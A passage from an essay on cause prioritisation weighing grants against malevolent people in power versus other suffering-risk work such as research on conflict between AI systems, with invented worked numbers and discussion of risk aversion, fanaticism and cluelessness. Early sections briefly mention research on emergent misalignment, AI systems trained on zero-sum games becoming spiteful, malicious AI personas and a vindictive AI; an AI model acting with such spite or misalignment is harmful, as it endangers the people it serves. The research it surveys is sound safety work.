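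That is good evidence that a small organisation can influence how large AI companies train their models. It is much weaker evidence that doing so prevents astronomical suffering, since nobody knows whether the models would otherwise have become dangerous. Further grants would also add less because the companies are already interested. OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed up on emergent misalignment, and would presumably continue without the funder's money.

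The centre has also investigated whether training AI systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. This is close to work on malevolence, but it studies machines rather than people. Unlike with dictators, researchers can run the same training thousands of times and change one thing at a time.

Near-miss research is at an earlier stage. One proposal, hyperexistential separation, is to design an AI so that no small error could turn its goal into the worst possible one. For example, if the goal contained no detailed description of human happiness and suffering, accidentally reversing its sign would be more likely to produce something pointless than torture. But an AI that knew nothing of suffering might cause it by accident, and it is unclear how to apply the proposal to models that learn about suffering from human writing.

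Promoting norms against cruelty, or against risking large-scale suffering, could help with almost every kind of s-risk as long as humans stay in control of the future. The movement to abolish slavery shows that moral norms can change enormously, but it took generations, and a funder would find it very hard to tell whether a particular campaign had made any difference.

Building the field means training people who can work on whichever of these problems turns out to matter most. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) reported that former summer fellows had gone on to organisations such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. The fellowship received a record number of applications in 2025 but took only four people, because the centre wanted to mentor them well.

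Work on malevolence has so far produced some essays and surveys, but no test that a company could use to screen its next chief executive. Comparing this record with that of research on AI models is slightly unfair, since hardly anyone has funded work on malevolence. But a grant for such work would still be riskier, because funders of AI model research can look at earlier results.

### How specialist organisations have chosen

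The Center on Long-Term Risk paid for Althaus's part in the 2020 essay on malevolence, and in 2023 it listed malevolent actors among its past research topics. Its review of 2025 doesn't list them as a research area. The areas it lists are the personas that AI models adopt, safe Pareto improvements and related research on bargaining, and "strategic readiness".

The centre chose to work on malicious personas because it considers them an especially worrying failure from an s-risk perspective. It also believes that others who have thought a lot about s-risks broadly share its enthusiasm for safe Pareto improvements. Strategic readiness means working out when it is safe to act, because many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks could have unintended effects.

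For 2026, the centre planned to hire one to three researchers to work on AI personas, one to work on strategic readiness, and a community coordinator. It was trying to raise $400,000 for these plans and its financial reserves. It had lost several staff, including two research leaders, and had cut back its community building as a result. Its priorities therefore partly reflect who was available, and are only moderate evidence that work on malevolence is less valuable.

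The Center for Reducing Suffering is even more closely connected to the case for reducing malevolence, because Baumann co-founded it. But it describes its research as an open-ended programme on how best to reduce suffering, which makes sense if nobody yet knows which approach is best. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) had a target of $200,000, announced plans to expand research and outreach in 2026, and invited applications for the second round of a fellowship that introduces people to s-risks.

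The two organisations were therefore looking for $600,000 in total, less than the funder has to give. A donor with $1 million could have met both targets and still had $400,000 for investigative journalism or background checks. The choice is harder for a donor with $20,000, or for one who would also consider larger recipients such as Forethought.

The effect of a grant also depends on who else would fund the work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists several institutional donors, including Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and these donors might fill the gap if this funder gave nothing. The Center for Reducing Suffering relies entirely on individual donors, so a large gift would probably make more difference there.

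A few years ago, 80,000 Hours was as excited to see some of its readers work on reducing malevolence as on its top priorities. It now gives the problem a lower rating, "sometimes recommended", though it still says that working on it "could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future". The rating concerns the long-term future in general rather than suffering in particular.

The shortage of high-impact opportunities behind that rating is a bigger problem for job seekers than for funders, who can create opportunities by paying researchers. But if no capable team has a plan ready, a funder would also have to find people, supervise them and judge their results, which might take a year. The interviews that 80,000 Hours recommends to readers of the profile are mostly about practical threats, such as AI-enabled coups and the theft of AI models, for which ordinary safeguards are the obvious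 response.

### Who would do the work

The best reply to worries about displacement is that most of the people who would work on malevolence would not otherwise do the rival work. Althaus and Baumann suggest careers in psychology and neuroscience for people suited to them. A neuroscientist who studies callousness can't easily switch to the mathematics of bargaining between AI systems, and a reporter who is good at finding a powerful man's former employees would probably have little use for that skill there. If they would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to s-risks, their work on malevolence takes no researchers away from the rival projects.

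This reply is convincing for many individuals but weaker for the field as a whole. Psychologists could help study AI personas, and some researchers already use psychological measures of dark traits to examine language models. Campaigners could promote laws on AI audits as readily as laws on screening politicians. A programme on malevolence would also need a manager who understands s-risks, and such people are scarce, as the departures from the Center on Long-Term Risk show.

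Money is much easier to move between causes than people are. A dollar spent on a startle test could have gone towards an AI researcher's salary, unless other s-risk organisations already had as much money as they could use well. In that case, more money would achieve little until they found someone to hire, so the funder could support a psychologist or a journalist while taking almost nothing away from other s-risk work.

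McAuliffe's suggestion of ordinary academic funding would cost even less. A psychologist who already has a salary and a laboratory could add a hard-to-fake measure to a study already planned. The funder might need only a few thousand dollars to find out whether the measure was worth pursuing, before diverting a large sum from other work.

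## How to weigh the objections in one funding decision

The funder with one million dollars can combine the objections by estimating how much expected suffering each possible grant would prevent:

benefit = total expected suffering × share due to the cause × fraction a full programme could avert × additionality × part of the programme the grant buys − expected harm

Additionality is the share of the result that would not have happened without the work. The share a grant buys depends on what the full programme would cost. If a full programme against malevolence would cost $100 million, and each dollar has the same effect, a $1 million grant buys 1% of the programme's effect.

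### A worked comparison

The table compares work against malevolence with work to prevent conflict between AI systems. All the numbers are invented, and the total of 100 units is arbitrary.

| Factor | Malevolence | AI conflict | Objections that affect the malevolence figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected suffering | 100 | 100 | None |
| Share due to the cause | 0.2 | 0.3 | Indifference, near misses and AI systems may cause more |
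| Fraction a full programme could avert | 0.05 | 0.03 | Replacements may be as bad, people can fake tests or refuse them, and selected embryos may grow up too late |
| Additionality | 0.5 | 0.8 | Ordinary security and other funders may prevent the same disasters |
| Part the grant buys | 0.01 | 0.005 | New science is expensive |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | Political abuse, stigma, false assurance |
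| Benefit | 0.005 | 0.0036 | |

A benefit of 0.005 would mean that a million dollars prevents one part in 20,000 of all expected astronomical suffering, which is implausibly cheap. The ratio between the two grants' benefits is more useful, because the unknown total of expected suffering cancels out. With these inputs, the malevolence grant does about 1.4 times as much good as the other grant.

Small changes to the estimates reverse the ranking. The AI conflict grant is better if the true value of the share, the fraction averted, the additionality or the part bought is more than 28 per cent below the table's figure for malevolence, and nobody can estimate any of these that precisely. For example, the ranking reverses if malevolent people account for less than 0.144 of expected suffering instead of 0.2. It also reverses if the malevolence grant has an expected harm of 0.002, which lowers its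 benefit to 0.003.

Suppose the funder is 90 per cent sure that each estimate of a share, a fraction averted or a part bought is within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the malevolence grant has only about a 58 per cent chance of being the better one. It could easily be twenty times as good as the other grant or a tenth as good. Choosing it would still be reasonable if the funder had to decide today, but building an organisation on so small an advantage would be a mistake.

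### Combining objections without counting them twice

Because the factors multiply, each objection removes a proportion of whatever the others leave. If two objections each remove 60 per cent of the benefit, 16 per cent of it remains. If any factor is zero, the grant achieves nothing. Proof that candidates can always beat a brain scan would therefore rule out funding the scan, but it would not affect background checks. Since "malevolence reduction" covers projects with different prospects, the funder should make a separate estimate for each one.

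Expected harm is subtracted from the estimated benefit, so it matters more when the benefit is small. A harm of 0.002 cancels 40 per cent of a benefit of 0.005. If malevolent people account for only half the assumed share of expected suffering, the benefit falls to 0.0025 and the same harm cancels 80 per cent of it. Some harms, however, shrink along with the benefit because they occur only if the work succeeds. For example, keeping a malevolent person from power can prevent extinction, and so allow a larger future with more suffering in it. Other harms, such as a government misusing a published test, can occur even if the test never stops a tyrant.

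A funder can easily count one objection twice. Suppose malevolent rulers would preside over 20% of expected suffering, but half of that suffering would also happen under their replacements. The funder can account for this by lowering the share to 10% or by halving the fraction averted, but doing both would cut the estimated benefit to a quarter instead of a half. Similarly, if the fraction averted already includes only disasters that ordinary security at AI companies would miss, lowering additionality because of that security would count it twice.

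The value of other projects does not belong in the estimate of a malevolence grant's value. A funder who lowers that estimate because AI conflict research is promising, and then compares the grant with that research, has counted the research's value twice.

A catastrophe can also need two causes, such as a vindictive ruler and a vindictive AI. A funder choosing between two grants, one addressing each cause, is right to count that catastrophe in both causes' shares. But a funder who makes both grants cannot simply add their benefits, because the grants might prevent some of the same catastrophes.

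A less obvious error is to measure the share of malevolent people a programme stops instead of the share of suffering it averts. Suppose a programme stops 10 per cent of malevolent company heads and no dictators. If half of the malevolent people who could gain great power are company heads, the programme stops 5 per cent of them all. But if dictators would cause 90 per cent of the suffering and company heads the rest, it averts only 1 per cent of the suffering, and the benefit in the table falls from 0.005 to 0.001. This is a serious problem for screening, which works worst on the people who already have the most power.

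### Two kinds of risk aversion

The formula gives equal value to a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing 1,000 units of suffering and the certainty of preventing one unit. Many people would prefer the certainty. But *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that "risk aversion" can mean two things, which can favour opposite choices.

Some people are risk-averse about how the world turns out, so they give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose one grant lowers the chance of a future with 1,000 units of suffering by 0.1 percentage points, and another lowers the chance of a future with 20 units by 5 percentage points. Each prevents one unit on average. If the funder measures how bad a future is by the square of its suffering, the first grant is 50 times as good as the second.

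This risk aversion strengthens the case for reducing malevolence if sadistic dictators would cause the very worst futures. But an AI with a reversed goal might be as bad, so it may strengthen the case for rival projects just as much. It also makes backfires more serious, because a test that a would-be tyrant could use to exclude his rivals might slightly increase the chance of the worst outcome. Greaves and colleagues note that in general this kind of risk aversion can count for or against preventing catastrophes, although one might expect it to favour prevention.

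Other people are averse to the risk that their own efforts will make no difference. This aversion counts against almost any grant to prevent s-risks, since each will very probably prevent nothing, and especially against long shots such as embryo selection.

Greaves and colleagues object that people with this attitude may choose what is worse for the world. In one of their examples, restated here in terms of suffering, a coin toss decides whether the future will contain 20 units of suffering (heads) or 30 (tails), and the funder must choose a grant before the toss. The first grant removes 10 units either way. The second removes nothing on heads and 21 units on tails.

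| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering with no grant | 20 | 30 |
| Suffering with the first grant | 10 | 20 |
| Suffering with the second grant | 20 | 9 |

The first grant leaves an even chance of 10 or 20 units of suffering, and the second leaves an even chance of 9 or 20. The second is better if only the total matters, but a donor who dreads having achieved nothing may still choose the first.

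Donors with this attitude can also do worse as a group. In another example, two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both donors take the risk, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both choose the safe project because they are too afraid of saving nobody, they save the same number of lives but also do needless harm. Funders of different s-risk projects may be in a similar position. If nobody knows whether malevolent people or AI conflict will turn out to be the main danger, one funder's money may achieve nothing, even though the funders were right to cover both.

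Greaves and colleagues accept that wanting to make a difference oneself may express a wish for a meaningful life, and they don't claim it is immoral, but they doubt that it makes sense for people who seek meaning through doing good. Their objection seems right for a funder who aims to prevent suffering. It also undermines a common reason for splitting a donation, which is to lower the chance of having achieved nothing. A better reason to split the million dollars is that a small organisation may run out of good ways to spend it.

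### How long a long shot can be

A funder who multiplies probabilities by amounts of suffering has a different problem, because a large enough disaster can justify almost any gamble. Wilkinson (2020) accepts this implication in *In defense of fanaticism*. "Fanaticism" here means the view that any tiny chance of a benefit is better than any certain benefit, provided the uncertain benefit is large enough.

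One argument for this view compares a series of gambles. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain, and saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.999999, the chance of success after about 14 million steps is less than one in a million. Since each step seemed to be an improvement, the last gamble should be better than saving one life for certain.

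One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of the steps, for example by holding that no number of lives can make up for letting the probability fall below some threshold. Wilkinson grants that this may seem a minor drawback, but argues that people who reject the view face worse problems, such as having to let their choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He also gives reasons to distrust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

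The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value gives good results only over many repetitions, and that nobody lives long enough to repeat such gambles enough times. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so their gambles can average out even if one person's don't. This reply is convincing for independent gambles, but there may be only one chance to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

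The funder has to settle this dispute only if their case for reducing malevolence rests on a single unlikely scenario, such as an immortal sadist who controls a galaxy. They would then have to accept extreme gambles, and should also consider disasters that are even less likely but would involve even more suffering. A funder who expects malevolent people to cause harm in many fairly likely ways can support the work without accepting such gambles.

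A funder who prefers to ignore tiny probabilities must decide which ones to ignore. A sadist might have a 1 in 100 chance of controlling transformative AI, while a grant has only a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing it. Greaves and colleagues make a similar point about extinction, where the chance that a donation makes the difference is tiny but the chance of the disaster is not. Ignoring the donation's chance would again put the donor's own role ahead of the outcome.

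### When nobody knows whether a grant helps or harms

All these methods assume that the funder can at least roughly estimate whether a grant would do more good than harm. In his beginner's guide, DiGiovanni conceded that it may be very hard to tell which lasting states of the world are more prone to s-risks. DiGiovanni (2025) goes much further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, arguing that people cannot conceive of many of the relevant futures, a problem he calls unawareness, so they cannot list and weigh the possible outcomes as the formula requires. He also denies that anyone's intuitions about a project's overall effects account for the missing futures precisely enough.

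If he is right, the funder may be unable to rank the two grants. Suppose one reasonable set of guesses gives the benefits in the table, 0.005 for malevolence and 0.0036 for AI conflict. In another reasonable set, keeping malevolent people from power mainly prevents extinction, and the civilisation that survives spreads suffering through space. The benefits are then −0.002 and 0.001. The funder could take a weighted average of the two sets, but there may be no good reason to choose one weighting over another.

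This doesn't mean that the grants are equally good. If they were, a slight improvement to one, such as an extra $1,000, would make it the better choice. But a funder who can't tell whether either grant helps or harms still wouldn't know which is better after adding $1,000 to one.

Some critics reply that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average, so the funder can ignore them. The usual answer is that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly. Others object that the argument would apply equally to everyday acts such as eating a sandwich, since people can't list every possible consequence of those either. But people have eaten many sandwiches without serious harm and understand the effects fairly well, whereas nobody has ever observed how a grant affected the next million years.

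A third reply is that the argument sets too high a standard. A weak chess player can have a good reason for a move, such as protecting the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would do. Similarly, a funder can have a good reason to keep a sadist from controlling AI without knowing every consequence. This is the most persuasive of the three replies, but chess players know from many finished games that protecting the king tends to work, and the funder has no comparable record for the far future.

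The EA Forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* on this debate in August 2026. The organisers offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to move the debate (Tremlett and Aldred 2026, *Announcing*). The judges gave smaller prizes but did not award the large one. This is only weak evidence that DiGiovanni's argument has survived, because he was one of the three judges.

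Even if the argument succeeds, the funder still has other reasons to act, such as compassion for people alive today. One response is to set aside the effects that nobody can assess and compare the rest. Investigative journalism would then look better than research on bargaining between AI systems, because exposing an abusive politician can help people now. But journalism would have to compete with malaria prevention and other projects that help people now, and reducing s-risks would no longer be a reason to choose it.

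The funder could also keep the money until they know more. This makes sense if they expect to learn something useful soon, but waiting could mean missing the best opportunity if transformative AI is only a few years away.

A funder who rejects the argument can still use it to compare projects. It is strongest against projects whose value depends on a long chain of effects across the far future, and weaker against those that block a specific disaster shortly before it would happen. Stopping a known sadist from taking charge of a powerful AI system is probably good. It is much less clear whether making society slightly less narcissistic would reduce astronomical suffering.

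### Buying information before committing

A small research grant can be worthwhile even if the whole programme looks like a poor investment, because its results may change how the funder spends the rest of the money.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that new tests for malevolence can work, and that a million dollars spent on them would have a benefit of 0.02 if they can and zero if they can't. The expected benefit would be 0.002, which is less than the 0.0036 for AI conflict research, so the funder should choose AI conflict research over the part of the programme that depends on these tests.

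Suppose a $50,000 study could show for certain whether the tests can work. If they can, the funder spends the remaining $950,000 on them, for a benefit of 0.019. If they can't, the funder spends it on AI conflict research, for a benefit of 0.00342. The expected benefit is about 0.005, almost 40 per cent more than without the study.

But the study has to be reliable. If it gave the right answer only 70 per cent of the time, the average benefit would fall to about 0.0036, just under what the funder would get by skipping the study. A study also doesn't help the funder if no result would change the next grant, though it may still help other funders.

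A small grant also commits the funder to less. A programme with staff, an office and a public campaign is hard to close, and a published test may spread. A short study of whether a test works needs no campaign, and the funder can decide in advance who will see the details.

Before paying for the work, the funder should write down which results would end it, because researchers whose jobs depend on a project will tend to find reasons to continue. For example, if a study gave several physiological tests to the same people and found that the tests' errors overlap so much that five are hardly better than one, the funder would have little reason to pay for a sixth.

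A second study could pay people with strong dark traits to practise the test and then try to beat it. If they passed as often as harmless people, the funder should stop, because the test would not keep them out of the most powerful posts. Before either study, the funder could also ask the boards of AI companies whether they would ever act on such a test. If none would, making it more accurate would achieve nothing.

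Journalism and background checks need different stopping rules. The funder could pay for five investigations of people about to receive powerful posts, then ask the people who made the appointments what they learned from the reports. If they already knew everything important, or appointed the person regardless of the findings, the work added little. Five cases are too few to detect a small effect, but may be enough to show that the reports never reach the people who decide.

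A disappointing result should end only the projects it concerns. A failed brain scan study is not evidence against checking references. A successful study would not justify funding the whole cause either, because it would raise only the fraction averted and leave the share due to malevolent people just as uncertain. If the funder puts that share at 0.01, the malevolence grant in the table is worth 0.00025. Even a breakthrough that quadrupled the fraction averted would raise this only to 0.001, well below the value for AI conflict research, so the funder would have no reason to pay for the study.
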